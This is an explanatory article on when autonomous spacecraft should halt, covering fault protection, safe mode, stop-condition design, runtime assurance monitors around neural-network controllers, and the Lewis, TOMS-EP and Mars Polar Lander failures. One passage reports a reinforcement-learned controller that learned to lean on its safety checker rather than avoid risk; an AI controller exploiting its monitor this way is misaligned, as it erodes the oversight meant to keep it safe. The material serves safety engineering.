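# When autonomous spacecraft should stop: unclear authority, doubtful commands, uncertain collision risk and failed rollback

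## What does it mean for a spacecraft to stop?

An autonomous spacecraft carries out some of its operations without real-time instructions from the ground. Nearly every spacecraft does this to some degree, because radio contact is intermittent and some faults need a response before the next contact. Onboard software is now allowed to do more on its own. It turns satellites, fires their thrusters and chooses what their cameras look at, and the people responsible often find out afterwards. This raises the questions of when such a spacecraft should stop and what it should do once it has stopped.

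People on the ground follow a spacecraft through its telemetry, the data it sends down, including battery voltage, temperatures, instrument readings and which units have power. They control it with commands. NASA's survey of small-satellite technology distinguishes ground stations, which hold the antennas, from the mission operations centre, where controllers send commands and monitor the spacecraft's performance. Controllers load many commands ahead of time into an onboard schedule, which releases each one when the spacecraft's clock reaches the set time. According to *Operating Deep Space Autonomous Spacecraft* (Castano, Rossi and colleagues, 2023), the Cassini team had a draft command sequence two years before the main phase of its mission to Saturn, and began refining it about 20 weeks before it ran.

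A ground station can communicate with a satellite in low orbit only during a ground pass, when the satellite is above the station's horizon. Between passes the spacecraft depends on fault protection, the onboard software and hardware that detects faults and responds without waiting for the ground. Engineers also call this fault detection, isolation and recovery (FDIR). The European standard for this kind of design is *Space segment operability* (2025) from ECSS, the body in which the European Space Agency, national agencies and industry agree on common standards. It requires a spacecraft to deal with a failure at the lowest level that can handle it, for instance by retrying a message on a data bus, and to pass it to a higher level, and ultimately to the ground, only if that does not work.

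### Why a spacecraft cannot pull over

A satellite in orbit cannot stop the way a car with a doubtful engine can stop at the roadside. At an altitude of 500 kilometres, it travels at about 7.6 kilometres a second. That speed keeps it in orbit because gravity bends its path while its forward motion carries it around the Earth instead of into it. Software does not supply this speed, so the satellite keeps moving if the software stops running. Shedding the speed on purpose would take far more propellant than satellites carry, and the satellite would then fall into the atmosphere.

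The effects of a thruster firing also outlast the firing. A push of one centimetre a second along the direction of flight puts a satellite on a slightly higher, slower orbit. By the standard equations of relative motion, it then falls behind where it would otherwise have been by about 2.6 kilometres a day until corrected. Halting a burn halfway therefore leaves the satellite in an unplanned orbit. Thummala, Rice and Falco (2026) point out in *Why is Space Cybersecurity Unique?* that correcting an orbit uses up a finite supply of propellant, and that a satellite can end up in an orbit it lacks the fuel to leave.

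The body of the spacecraft also needs constant attention. Its solar arrays have to face the Sun, its radiators have to face away, and its heaters have to run while it crosses the Earth's shadow. Thummala and colleagues describe how these needs interact: badly pointed arrays drain the batteries, and batteries that freeze in shadow permanently lose capacity. A component that passes its temperature limits can be damaged within minutes to hours. For a spacecraft, stopping therefore always means switching to a simpler activity that keeps it alive.

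### Why the ground is often too late

People on the ground could judge whether a spacecraft should stop, but geometry limits how often they can help. A ground station loses sight of a satellite once the satellite has moved an angle ψ around the Earth from the point directly overhead, where cos ψ = R / (R + h), R is the Earth's radius and h is the satellite's height. With ψ in radians, a pass lasts at most ψT/π, where T is the orbital period. At 500 kilometres, T is about 95 minutes, so the longest possible pass is under 12 minutes.

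Suppose that a fault appears just after a pass has ended. Telemetry describing it cannot come down until the next pass, roughly one orbit later. Engineers then need time to work out what happened and prepare commands, and those commands must wait for another pass. Thummala and colleagues write this as a lower bound:

response time ≥ one orbit + analysis time + one orbit

For a 90-minute orbit and one hour of analysis, that is 90 + 60 + 90 = 240 minutes, or four hours.

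The sum is better treated as a working figure than a strict minimum. If passes came exactly once an orbit, engineers who finished in an hour would catch the pass half an hour later, and the total would be three hours. More stations or a relay satellite would shorten it further. But the total could also be longer, because an hour is quick for diagnosing an unfamiliar fault, and the Earth turns beneath the orbit, so a single station may have contact with a satellite on a few successive orbits and then lose it for many hours. All these figures are far too long for the example Thummala and colleagues use, a spacecraft with a five-minute window in which to manoeuvre towards an imaging target.

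Onboard planning probably lengthens the middle term. A fixed command sequence either runs as expected or exits early because of a fault, so operators can quickly see which happened. Castano and colleagues explain that small changes in conditions can lead an onboard planner to take very different but legitimate courses, and that operators then have to work out what the software did and why.

Radio signals take more than half an hour to reach Jupiter, so controllers have to authorise a spacecraft's behaviour there well in advance. For crewed vehicles, NASA's *HR-39* requires that any function whose loss would be catastrophic can run without support from Earth, and the accompanying guidance extends this to cases where the crew is absent or incapacitated.

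### What already runs without the ground

ECSS defines four levels of autonomy for executing a mission. At E1, controllers run the spacecraft mainly in real time. At E2, it follows a schedule they have loaded. At E3, it also reacts to events. At E4, it receives goals and re-plans its activities to meet them.

Much of the autonomous software on spacecraft does routine work. *Space AI* (2025), a survey, lists onboard software that helps satellites climb to their working orbits, compensates for atmospheric drag and keeps the members of a constellation spaced. Other functions manage power, temperature and pointing, and put the satellite into safe mode when readings look wrong. SpaceX's Starlink satellites also steer themselves around other objects.

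Learned controllers are newer, and *LeLaR* (2025) reports the first demonstration in orbit of an AI-based attitude controller, which governs the direction a satellite points. The team had it repeat the same turn on a small satellite called InnoCube, then run through a series of orientations, and compared the results with simulation and with the satellite's conventional controller. They scored only the steady pointing at the end of each turn, because the movement itself was hard to observe and to repeat. The tests therefore give good evidence of the controller's final pointing but little evidence of its behavior during a turn, which a stop rule has to monitor.

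*A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (2026) describes flight tests in which a second neural network kept a satellite pointed at its target and a sensor turned away from the Sun. The network's behaviour in flight closely matched the ground simulations, although the team made the comparison afterwards, using the real starting conditions. *Learning in Orbit* (2026) reports training a model aboard a spacecraft in August 2025 and using a model that processes thermal images to control where the craft pointed.

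Companies are also moving toward more autonomous spacecraft. SatNews' *Shield AI and Sedaro Validate On-Orbit AI Pilot and Edge Autonomy* (2026) reported a test of AI pilot software on a satellite in low orbit in August, and in November SatNews' *Ubotica Demonstrates Autonomous Onboard Satellite Scheduling for Maritime Surveillance* (2026) described a satellite that schedules its own work. AstroForge, an asteroid-mining company, plans to launch a mission in 2027 that would receive no commands from the ground after leaving its rocket (Wall, 2026, *Asteroid-mining company AstroForge to launch world's 1st autonomous space mission in 2027*). If the company keeps to that plan, any stop during the flight will have to come from rules already on board.

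### Stopping an action, the autonomy or the spacecraft

"Stop" can apply to a single action, to the software that chooses actions, or to the spacecraft's whole mission. *Autonomy at Levels for Spacecraft* (Baker, Wojcik and Phillips, 2025) distinguishes autonomy, which determines what needs doing, from control loops, which do it. Its example of a control loop is the motor that keeps a solar array turned to the Sun. When the current from the panels drops, the loop changes the pointing without outside involvement. An operator can switch off the software that decides where the satellite should look next and leave that motor running.

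Cancelling an action, dropping a goal and switching off autonomy are different, and confusing them can stop too little or too much. On an E4 spacecraft, cancelling one observation leaves its goal in place, so the planner may schedule the observation again. Switching off all autonomy would also disable fault protection, which is itself autonomous. To guard against both problems, ECSS requires that the ground be able to enable or disable each autonomous function separately. It also forbids any automatic reconfiguration that leaves the spacecraft without fault protection, except as a last resort.

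Halts also differ in severity. The table runs from the mildest to the one that nobody can undo; the examples are illustrations.

| Grade of halt | What stops | What carries on | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse a command | One instruction | Everything else | Software blocks a change of mode because the preconditions do not hold |
| Cancel a planned burn | One scheduled action | The rest of the schedule | Controllers delete a thruster firing after better tracking data shows no need for it |
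| Hold position | An approach to another object | Active control of the distance | A servicing craft waits 200 metres from the satellite it came to repair |
| Back away | The approach, and the stay nearby | Flight on a path that opens the distance | The same craft loses sight of its target and retreats |
| Switch off the autonomy, keep flying | One decision-making function | Pointing, power, radio, fault protection | Controllers disable a neural-network pointing controller and return to the conventional one |
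| Enter safe mode | Mission work | Power, temperature control, radio | An instrument locks up and the flight software restarts in a reduced state |
| Shut down for good | Everything | Nothing on board | A satellite at the end of its life empties its tanks and disconnects its batteries |

Even the mild grades of stopping need care. ECSS requires software to block forbidden mode changes, but also requires that the ground be able to force one in exceptional circumstances. Cancelling also carries a risk. If controllers suspend the onboard schedule and later resume it, a burn command whose time passed in between could fire late, so ECSS forbids the schedule from releasing it.

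A spacecraft that holds position near another object or backs away from it stops only in relation to that object. Both maneuvers use thrusters and propellant and depend on knowing where the object is. Switching off the autonomy requires a simpler system to take over. A separate monitor can make that handover in flight by replacing unsafe commands, which engineers call runtime assurance.

Safe mode is a spacecraft's general-purpose way to stop. NASA's software engineering handbook describes a safe state as one in which the spacecraft has a stable temperature and orientation, has more power than it needs, can receive commands, transmits a signal, and needs no immediate attention. It should be able to stay in that state until somebody responds, and NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory gives 14 days as a typical duration. For deep-space missions, ECSS recommends ten days more than the longest period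 during which the Sun blocks radio contact.

The U.S. Air Force's *self aid in space* compares a stopped spacecraft to an unconscious person, whose breathing and heartbeat continue without direction. The satellite's equivalent is a set of commands that go straight from the radio receiver to the hardware, bypassing the onboard computer. Under ECSS standards, a spacecraft that cannot reach safe mode falls back to survival mode, where contact with the ground may be intermittent and recovery extremely complex.

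Because a spacecraft loses so much working time in safe mode, ECSS allows entry only when a fault affects a function critical to the whole spacecraft, and it requires recovery to take place under ground control. Safe modes have also failed. For events that must happen on time, NASA instead requires fault protection to restore what it can and complete the event.

### The five parts of a stop condition

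A stop condition is a stated condition that, when met, makes a spacecraft or its operators halt an autonomous action. A complete one specifies what the system measures, the limit, how long the reading must stay beyond the limit, the response, and who or what may lift the halt. In an invented example, a spacecraft switches off its camera if the battery reads below 24 volts for five consecutive seconds, and leaves it off until the ground commands it on.

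Designers tend to give the first two parts most of their attention, but the duration matters as much. One corrupted sample can cross any limit, so ECSS forbids fault protection from triggering on a single sample. It also asks for limits far enough from normal values to avoid false alarms, but not so far that they endanger the mission. In routine operation, it requires a function that the ground has disabled to stay disabled until the ground enables it again.

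NOS3's *Scenario*, a tutorial for a NASA small-satellite simulator, shows such a condition in working software. An instrument on an imaginary satellite occasionally locks up. The simulator uses NASA's reusable flight software, cFS, whose Limit Checker application compares telemetry with preset thresholds, reports any violation and can start a stored sequence of commands. In the tutorial, it checks once a second whether the spacecraft is in Science mode and the instrument's status code is nonzero. If both are true, the stored sequence disables the instrument's software, cuts the instrument's power and restarts the flight software, which comes up in safe mode.

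The walkthrough does not discuss how long the fault must last, but under the ECSS rule one bad status reading would not be enough. The fifth part appears in how the designers arm their rule. They turn it off in safe mode, because an active rule could restart the spacecraft repeatedly if the instrument were still broken. The rule comes back on only when the spacecraft returns to Science mode.

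## How is a stop rule built?

A stop rule begins with a hazard, something that could damage the spacecraft or another object. Engineers turn the hazard into a limit on a quantity the spacecraft can measure, write a monitor that compares the measurement with the limit, and choose how the spacecraft responds when the measurement crosses it.

*The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (Hobbs, Phillips and colleagues, 2025) describes how this worked in STARS, a three-year US Air Force Research Laboratory project on satellites that inspect and service other satellites. The team started by analysing hazards and derived limits from them. To avoid hitting the satellite under inspection, the inspector has to keep a minimum distance, slow down as it gets closer, and fly only along paths that would miss the other satellite if the inspector's thrusters failed. Other hazards led to limits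 on temperature, battery charge, rates of turn and total fuel use, and to a ban on pointing delicate sensors at the Sun.

A monitor can check a rule like "slow down as it gets closer" only if the rule sets numerical limits. Dunlap, Hibbard and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking*, simulated an approach with a speed limit of 0.2 metres a second plus about 0.004 metres a second for every metre of distance. The limit is 4.3 metres a second at one kilometre, 0.6 at 100 metres and 0.2 at contact.

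### Leaving room to brake

A limit also has to leave room for the response. The tutorial *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles an hour. The car has not yet broken the rule against hitting the wall, but no driver could prevent the crash. The tutorial therefore counts a state as safe only if the vehicle can still avoid breaking any rule from then on, and the monitor has to keep the vehicle within that smaller set of states.

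For a spacecraft moving in a straight line towards a zone it must not enter, the halt has to begin at this distance:

halt distance = v²/2a + vt + e

Here v is the closing speed, a is the deceleration the thrusters can provide, t is the delay between the reading and the start of braking, and e is the largest error in the measured distance. In an invented example, a craft closes at 0.2 metres a second and can decelerate at 0.005 metres a second squared, with a 10-second delay and 3 metres of navigation error. Braking takes 4 metres, the craft covers 2 metres during the delay, and the error adds 3, so the halt must begin 9 metres from the zone.

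At 0.4 metres a second, the braking distance quadruples to 16 metres and the craft travels another 4 metres during the delay. The total is 23 metres, so a monitor with a fixed 9-metre limit would act far too late. The formula leaves out the small accelerations that orbital motion adds between two nearby craft, so a real design would need more margin.

### How long a reading must last

Arithmetic supports the ECSS rule against acting on a single sample. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a monitor without that rule checks once a second and has a one-in-a-million chance of a false alarm each time. A healthy spacecraft would then halt about every million seconds, or 11.6 days. With 14 such monitors, the number of constraints STARS set out to enforce, it would halt about every 20 hours.

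Designers cut this rate by requiring bad readings to last for a minimum duration, which engineers call persistence. If the monitor needs three bad readings in a row and the errors are independent, the chance of a false halt falls to one in a billion billion. Waiting for three readings slows the response, because the third arrives two seconds after the first. A craft closing at 0.2 metres a second travels another 0.4 metres in that time, which the designer has to add to the halt distance.

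The calculation fails if the errors are correlated. If a sensor sticks at a bad value, its readings stay bad, and false halts go back to one every 12 days. In a milder case, a fault begins once in a million checks and each bad reading has an even chance of being followed by another. A quarter of the faults then last at least three checks, which gives a false halt every 46 days. Persistence can also miss a real fault, because flickering readings may never produce three bad ones in a row.

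Melcher, Cruz and colleagues, in *Abort Trigger False Positive and False Negative Analysis Methodology*, analyzed these errors for a trigger that warns a rocket's crew to escape when the pressure in a propellant tank falls too low. In their example, three flight computers each average the readings of four sensors and recommend an abort once the average has stayed past a threshold for a set period. One sensor that fails to zero lowers the average by a quarter, which can look like a leak. Because the failure lasts, the waiting period does not filter it out. A sensor stuck at its maximum can hide a real leak. They therefore added software that discards suspect readings before the averaging, and showed how to calculate its effect on both kinds of error. Their failure rates are partly fictitious because the real ones for NASA's Space Launch System are not public, so the paper supports the method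 but not any particular rate.

How many false alarms are tolerable depends on how much harm each one does. A lift door that reopens for no reason does little harm compared with one that closes on a person. Far fewer false alarms are tolerable in Auto GCAS, a system that takes over an F-16 fighter when it is about to hit the ground. Hobbs and colleagues report in their tutorial that one pilot expected pilots to switch it off after a single needless takeover. To find a limit that pilots would accept, its developers had them dive at the ground and pull up when they felt they had to. The developers then classed a takeover as acceptable if it came less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment to avoid a crash.

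### Ignoring what is known to be false

Some misleading readings are predictable. Starting an engine or unfolding a leg can briefly disturb a sensor, so designers make the monitor ignore the sensor during that time. This is called blanking. In 1998, NASA's asteroid probe NEAR cut short an important burn when the jolt from starting the engine exceeded a limit. NASA probably lost Mars Polar Lander in 1999 because of a related mistake.

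The lander's software was designed to shut down the descent engines when sensors in the legs detected the ground. SpaceNews' *Testimony Before the House Science Committee* records that, in ground tests, the sensors also gave a false touchdown signal when the legs unfolded, which in flight happened while the lander was still on its parachute. The software accepted any signal that lasted for two consecutive readings. According to Dr. Dobb's, a programming magazine, it began using the touchdown data at a height of 40 metres. If it had already accepted a false signal, the engines would have shut down at once, and the lander would have hit the surface at 22 metres a second. Investigators found the evidence for this sequence compelling, but they had no data from the descent and could not rule out other causes.

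Two readings were too few to screen out a disturbance that engineers already knew about. Ignoring the sensors above 40 metres did not help, because the software kept the earlier false signal instead of clearing it. Engineers had meant the software to ignore this signal, but the written requirement did not describe the signal. NASA's *Probable Scenario for Mars Polar Lander Mission Loss (1998)* (2001) adds that no test plan called for checking immunity to such signals, and that engineers did not repeat the full leg-deployment test after correcting a wiring error.

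### Keeping the monitor independent

A monitor is useful only if it keeps working when the system it checks fails. Runtime assurance partly achieves this by making the monitor independent of how the main controller works. The monitor uses only the state of the craft and the command, so the same monitor can check a human pilot, a conventional program or a neural network.

It may still share a sensor, a computer or a power supply with the controller, so one fault can disable both. In the rocket example, each pair of sensors depends on one set of electronics, and a single failure in that set removes half the readings. This is why Melcher and colleagues count common-cause failures as well as random ones.

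A faulty monitor can also cause the accident it is meant to prevent. Auto GCAS could roll an aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground if its navigation unit failed, so its rules forbid it to act when a supporting system has failed. Hobbs and colleagues describe an extra monitor that looks for stale or implausible data. They also describe an interlock, which blocks a manoeuvre when the manoeuvre itself would be dangerous, such as when two machines are physically joined. If a spacecraft disables its monitor because it lacks good data, it then needs a deadline for backing away.

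### Lifting the halt

Some halts, called unlatched, end as soon as the reading returns to within its limit. A latched halt continues until a separate condition is met, such as reaching a set time or position, or receiving a command from an operator.

An unlatched halt can switch on and off repeatedly. In one of the four designs that Dunlap and colleagues simulated, control switched rapidly between the main controller and the backup, which can wear out moving parts and interrupt equipment. The usual fix is hysteresis, which means setting the release limit further inside the safe range than the trip limit. For instance, a craft that halts 9 metres from a forbidden zone might resume only after it has backed off to 15 metres.

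Dunlap and colleagues match the release rule to the seriousness of the problem. Small corrections end at once. If these are not enough, if a fault undermines them, or if an operator wants time to investigate odd behaviour, a backup controller takes over and the halt latches. In their docking problem, the backup steers the craft onto an ellipse around the other satellite, where it can stay without using fuel. The last resort is safe mode. *Foundation Models for Autonomous Space Robotics* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) suggests a milder response to stale observations, which may call for a slower approach or for finding the target again before making contact.

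### Runtime assurance

Runtime assurance builds the monitor and the response into the control loop. In its simplest form, the Simplex architecture, the monitor predicts where each command from the main controller would lead. If the result is safe, the command goes through. Otherwise a switch replaces it with a command from a simpler backup controller. Engineers can then fly a main controller they cannot fully verify, provided they have carefully verified the monitor, switch and backup controller.

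Auto GCAS works this way with a human as the main controller. In May 2016, a student pilot passed out in a turn, and his F-16 dived from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The system rolled the wings level and pulled up.

An explicit monitor, one of two kinds, judges safety with a formula that engineers worked out before the flight. For example, the braking rule, ignoring delay and navigation error, counts a craft at distance d as safe if 2ad − v² is not negative. The check needs little computing, but such formulas are hard to find for complicated craft and are often too cautious.

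An implicit monitor predicts the trajectory instead. At each step, it simulates the backup manoeuvre from the position and speed the command would produce. It accepts the command only if the simulated craft stays within its limits and ends somewhere it can remain safely, such as the parking ellipse. This method works better in complicated or changing situations, but its predictions become less reliable further ahead. When Dunlap and colleagues timed their designs, the implicit switching monitor took about 11 times as long to compute as the explicit one, even though it looked only five seconds ahead.

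### Switching and filtering

A switch discards an unsafe command. A filter changes it as little as it can, by solving a small optimisation problem at every step:

choose u to minimise ‖u − u_des‖², subject to ḣ + γh ≥ 0

u_des is the command the main controller requested, and u is the command the thrusters receive. The quantity h measures the safety margin, ḣ is its rate of change, and γ is a constant the designer chooses. The condition lets the margin shrink quickly while it is large and prevents it from shrinking once it reaches zero.

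With h = 2ad − v² from the braking rule, the condition becomes u ≤ γh/2v − a, where u is now the acceleration towards the zone. The table applies this to the earlier hypothetical craft, which is closing at 0.2 metres a second and has thrusters that can push or brake at up to 0.005 metres a second squared. It uses γ = 0.05 per second and ignores delay and navigation error. Each row is a separate snapshot.

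| Distance to the zone | What the filter allows | What a switch does |
|---|---|---|
| 12 m or more | Any command | Nothing |
| 10 m | Up to half thrust towards the zone | Nothing |
| 8 m | Coasting or braking | Nothing |
| 6 m | At least half braking | Nothing |
| 4 m | Full braking | Full braking |

The filter steps in earlier and more gently. A larger γ would delay it and make it more abrupt.

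*A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* calls these systems guardrails and also distinguishes recovery guardrails from reversionary ones. A recovery guardrail deals with one danger and then returns control. Auto GCAS is a recovery guardrail because it can only pull up. A reversionary guardrail replaces the autonomous controller with a simpler trusted one that can finish the mission.

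The limits a guardrail can enforce also depend on which commands it can change. If it can change only the waypoints (target positions or orientations) that the autonomy requests, it cannot directly enforce limits on torque or speed. A guardrail that can change the low-level commands can enforce many limits at once.

### How STARS bounds a neural network

The main controller in STARS is a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions in simulation and receives rewards for good results. The network proposes a thrust or a turn based on the satellite's state and the mission's goals. A checker modifies any proposal that violates a limit and passes the rest on unchanged.

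The team defines an autonomous system as one that pursues goals "within delegated and bounded authority". Under their plan, an operator delegates authority by choosing which trained network will fly the mission, and sets the bounds by entering limits into the checker, ranking them, and switching individual limits on or off. If the results are still unacceptable, the operator overrides the network with scripted commands.

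A filter enforces most of the limits together. The fuel limit needs a switch because the team could not write it in the form the filter requires. The ranking matters because limits can conflict. For example, a satellite may have to turn its panels towards the Sun to recharge while keeping its sensors pointed away from it.

In one of the training experiments, the checker was active and the team did not penalise the network for triggering it. The network came to depend on the checker in risky situations instead of learning to avoid them. Frequent interventions may therefore indicate a poor controller, and a sensible design would count them and halt if there were too many.

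STARS evaluated its mission in simulation and left tests of the operator interface for later. *A Practical Framework* reports on a neural network controller in orbit but leaves the guardrail's performance for a later account. So neither source shows how well a filter works in flight.

### What the guarantee assumes

Runtime assurance guarantees mathematically that a craft that starts in the safe set stays there, whatever the main controller commands. The proof depends on a correct model of how the craft moves. Hobbs and colleagues state in the tutorial that the guarantee is invalid if the model differs significantly from the real system.

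Designers can allow for some error by adding an unknown disturbance to the model and accepting only commands that are safe for every disturbance up to a stated size. The safety proof does not cover larger disturbances, such as the push from a badly leaking thruster. Raising the limit covers more cases but shrinks the region in which the main controller can work.

The backup also has to work. If the thrusters in the braking example delivered only half their expected deceleration, braking would take 8 metres instead of 4, and a halt that began 9 metres out could end 4 metres inside the forbidden zone.

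*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) weakens this assumption by showing that checks during operation can replace advance proof that the backup controller is safe. In such a scheme, according to the tutorial, the system stores the last plan that passed the check and follows it if the backup fails to produce a new safe one. Mehmood and colleagues used their method to prevent collisions among simulated F-16s whose neural network controllers sometimes gave unsafe commands. Engineers no longer have to trust the backup's calculations, but they still have to trust the hardware that carries out the stored plan.

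The guarantee also covers only the limits somebody wrote down. All four designs that Dunlap and colleagues compared kept the approaching craft within its speed limits. But the study set no limits on thruster failure or pointing, and it showed each design's behaviour in only one simulated approach.

### Keep the mission going, or stop it?

Engineers disagree about how often a checker should end the mission. *A Practical Framework* favours guardrails that modify commands, because they avoid "'safe mode' responses that functionally stop the mission". Its case is strongest for flight tests, which are short and rare and produce their most useful data close to the limits. A checker that ended the test at every limit would waste much of the test time. Dunlap and colleagues also recommend filters for operational use when the computer can handle them, because filters interfere less and cope better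 with several limits at once.

The argument for a full stop is that people can verify it. Switching to one prepared manoeuvre involves little logic, and engineers can test the manoeuvre thoroughly in advance. Operators also find the switch easier to understand and trust. In the docking comparison, the explicit filter took about three times as long to compute as the explicit switch, which matters on a slow spacecraft processor. The tutorial advises against any runtime assurance where a simple controller would do the job, because a checker adds cost, parts that can fail and openings for an attacker.

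A filter is the better choice when the craft is in good working order but its controller has commanded more than is safe. If the sensors, the thrusters or the model are in doubt, the filter's calculations are also in doubt. A latched halt is then better, as long as the craft has somewhere safe to halt.

A filter also needs a fallback stop for when its optimisation problem has no solution. This can happen because the limits conflict or because a disturbance has already pushed the craft outside the safe set. Hobbs and colleagues say that designers should provide a backup controller for that case.

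## When does stopping make things worse?

A stop rule works only if the halted state is safer than the action it interrupts. Safe mode is safer only if sensors, software and often thrusters keep the spacecraft turned towards the Sun. In 1997, NASA lost a satellite because its safe-mode design failed to do this.

### The loss of Lewis

Lewis was a small Earth-observing satellite that TRW built for NASA under its "faster, better, cheaper" policy. It entered a temporary orbit at 300 kilometres on 23 August 1997 and was due to climb to 523 kilometres within a month. Controllers lost contact with it three days after launch. The Lewis Spacecraft Mission Failure Investigation Board (1998) blamed a flawed safe mode and a ground team that trusted it and left the satellite unwatched.

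TRW's specification required safe mode to keep the satellite powered and pointed for at least 72 hours without help from the ground. To do this, Lewis pointed one of its axes at the Sun and fired thrusters to correct drift. Its single two-axis gyroscope could detect the satellite tipping away from the Sun but not rolling about the line to the Sun. The designers believed they did not need to measure the roll, and a panel facing the Sun does keep facing it as the satellite rolls.

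The roll mattered because of the satellite's shape. A rigid body has three perpendicular axes, and it is hardest to spin about one, easiest about another and in between about the third. Lewis pointed this third, intermediate axis at the Sun. Spin about the intermediate axis is unstable, which is why a tennis racket flipped end over end also twists in the air.

The board concluded that a small imbalance between thrusters slowly spun Lewis up about this axis, where no sensor measured the rotation. Some of the rotation then shifted to an axis that the gyro did cover, and the thrusters fired repeatedly to counter it. Lewis's software had a stop condition that disabled the thrusters if they fired for more than 225 milliseconds about any axis in any 61.4 seconds, to save fuel and prevent an accidental spin-up.

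When the rule tripped, the software disabled the first set of thrusters and handed control to the backup computer, which used the second set. These also fired too much, so the software disabled them, leaving nothing to control the satellite's orientation. Its spin moved to the axis with the largest moment of inertia, the satellite turned by up to 90 degrees, and the solar arrays ended up nearly edge-on to the Sun.

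The crew had already seen several signs of trouble with Lewis. At first contact it was running on its backup computer for no known reason, and the recorder holding the launch data would not play back. On 25 August, after returning it to the main computer, the crew lost contact with it for two orbits. When contact resumed, Lewis was out of control, about 28 degrees off the Sun, with 43% of its battery charge gone. The crew restored safe mode, watched it hold for four hours with a full battery, and went off shift. The board's report gives their absence as about nine hours in one passage and 12 in others. No ground station was available for seven of those hours, but the flat spin began later, when stations could have reached Lewis and nobody was on duty.

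By the time the crew found Lewis turning twice a minute, its battery had lost about 72% of its charge, and by the next pass it had lost 82%. Passes lasted about five minutes, so the crew hurriedly prepared to re-enable the second set of thrusters and fire three one-second pulses against the spin. Lewis executed only the first pulse, because the crew had addressed the other two incorrectly. No station heard from it again, and it burned up on 28 September.

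### How a failed safe mode passed its tests

Engineers had simulated Lewis's safe mode for about twice the required 72 hours, and it remained stable. They had adapted the simulation from one for TOMS, an earlier TRW satellite that pointed a stable axis at the Sun. The simulation left out thruster imbalance and initial roll, and assumed the final orbit, where drag disturbs a satellite less than at 300 kilometres. A test with real hardware lasted 100 minutes. After the loss, engineers added the imbalance, and the simulated satellite lost control much as the real one had. Another team working on a similar design had already found this instability by analysis and kept more than one gyro running in safe mode.

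TRW also relied on the untested 72-hour figure when it planned staffing. Because it intended to take one main image per working day and believed safe mode could last three days, it decided that a single crew was enough even for the first month. This meant Lewis might have to wait longer for help. Meanwhile, a radio-frequency conflict with a classified programme had lengthened the daily gap in ground contact from under three hours to seven, and managers accepted this because they could still collect the science data.

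### TOMS-EP and the temporary mode that did not end

A year later, a TOMS satellite nearly failed in the opposite way. According to Robertson, Sabelhaus and colleagues in *The Recovery of TOMS-EP*, a charged particle probably corrupted a number in the main computer on 13 December 1998. The satellite's estimate of its position jumped by almost 10,000 kilometres in 33 seconds, and the software switched to the backup computer and entered safe mode. It had done so six times before without harm.

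This safe mode had two stages. In the first, thrusters kept the satellite pointed at the Sun, which could use a lot of fuel but was meant to be brief. In the second, the satellite spun about its Sun-pointing axis and needed very little fuel. Before spinning up, it waited at least ten minutes for its reaction wheels, which turn it in normal operation, to run down. But the friction in their bearings had fallen by more than 60% in under two years, while a ground test had shown a fall of less than 25% in three. So after ten minutes, the wheels still held at least a quarter of their momentum, and the satellite wobbled as it spun up.

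The wobble exposed a software flaw. One flag both switched the second-stage controller on and off and signalled the end of the spin-up. The first-stage controller could also change this flag, and it ran four times for every time the transition logic read the flag. When the wobble carried the Sun more than 12 degrees off centre, the first-stage controller set the flag back before the logic could read it. The satellite therefore stayed in the first stage while spinning, and its thrusters fired continuously against a rotation they could not remove. Slight misalignments made some of the thrust speed up the spin. The remaining 11 kilograms of fuel ran out in about six hours.

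Controllers could have disabled the thrusters on any of the four passes in that time. Robertson and colleagues find it understandable that they did not. The satellite faced the Sun at every contact, its safe-mode telemetry did not include the roll rate, and the tank pressure fell only from 84 to 77 pounds per square inch before a reading of 9 showed that the fuel was gone.

The thruster-firing limit that led to the loss of Lewis would have saved most of TOMS-EP's fuel. TOMS-EP could survive without thrusters because it pointed its most stable axis at the Sun, and it kept facing the Sun after its fuel ran out. Its safe mode used a single two-axis gyro, as Lewis's did, although the Lewis board reports that TOMS measured rotation about three axes. The choice of axis therefore probably mattered more than the gyros. Whether it is safe to stop firing thrusters depends on how the spacecraft will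 move without them.

TOMS-EP also had limited time. Its axis was drifting away from the Sun by two or three degrees a day, and engineers expected a serious loss of power within two weeks. Fuel left in the pipes turned the axis back by almost 10 degrees, which gained several more days. From 28 to 31 December, the team then slowed the spin with magnetic torque rods, electromagnets that push against the Earth's magnetic field.

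Afterwards, they changed the software so that only processor faults and faults requiring a power reconfiguration triggered the old safe mode, while other faults triggered a magnetic one. They advise later missions to reach the safe orientation with wheels instead of thrusters where possible, because a fault in a wheel-based mode cannot use fuel and can add only limited spin.

### Past the commitment point

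Some actions have a commitment point, after which stopping leaves the spacecraft worse off than finishing. A clear example is an orbit-insertion burn, in which a spacecraft arriving at a planet fires its engine to slow down enough for the planet's gravity to hold it.

Suppose a spacecraft approaches Mars at 2.7 kilometres a second and passes 400 kilometres above the surface. Gravity has sped it up to 5.47 kilometres a second by then, and anything faster than 4.75 escapes. The planned burn slows it by 1 kilometre a second over 25 minutes. The table shows the result of stopping the burn at different times, assuming for simplicity that all the braking happens at the closest point.

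| When the engine stops | Speed removed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| It never starts | 0 | Flies past Mars with all its propellant |
| After 10 minutes | 400 m/s | Flies past Mars with about 40% of the burn's propellant gone |
| After 20 minutes | 800 m/s | Enters an orbit that takes about 4 days |
| After 25 minutes, as planned | 1,000 m/s | Enters an orbit that takes about 17 hours |

Mars captures the spacecraft about 18 minutes into the burn. Stopping before then is worse than never starting, because the spacecraft fails to enter orbit and has also used propellant that a second attempt would need. The commitment point is therefore ignition. Stopping after 18 minutes does less harm, because the spacecraft is in orbit and may be able to correct its path later.

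This changes how much evidence should trigger a stop. Let p be the probability that an alarm is real, C the loss from carrying on with a real fault, and S the loss from halting. If halting would deal with the fault, it is the better choice when

pC > S

While the spacecraft coasts between planets, halting loses a few days of work. If that loss is a hundredth of C, a suspicion of just over 1% justifies a halt. In the first 18 minutes of the burn, S is nearly the whole mission, so only a fault that is almost certain to destroy the spacecraft justifies stopping.

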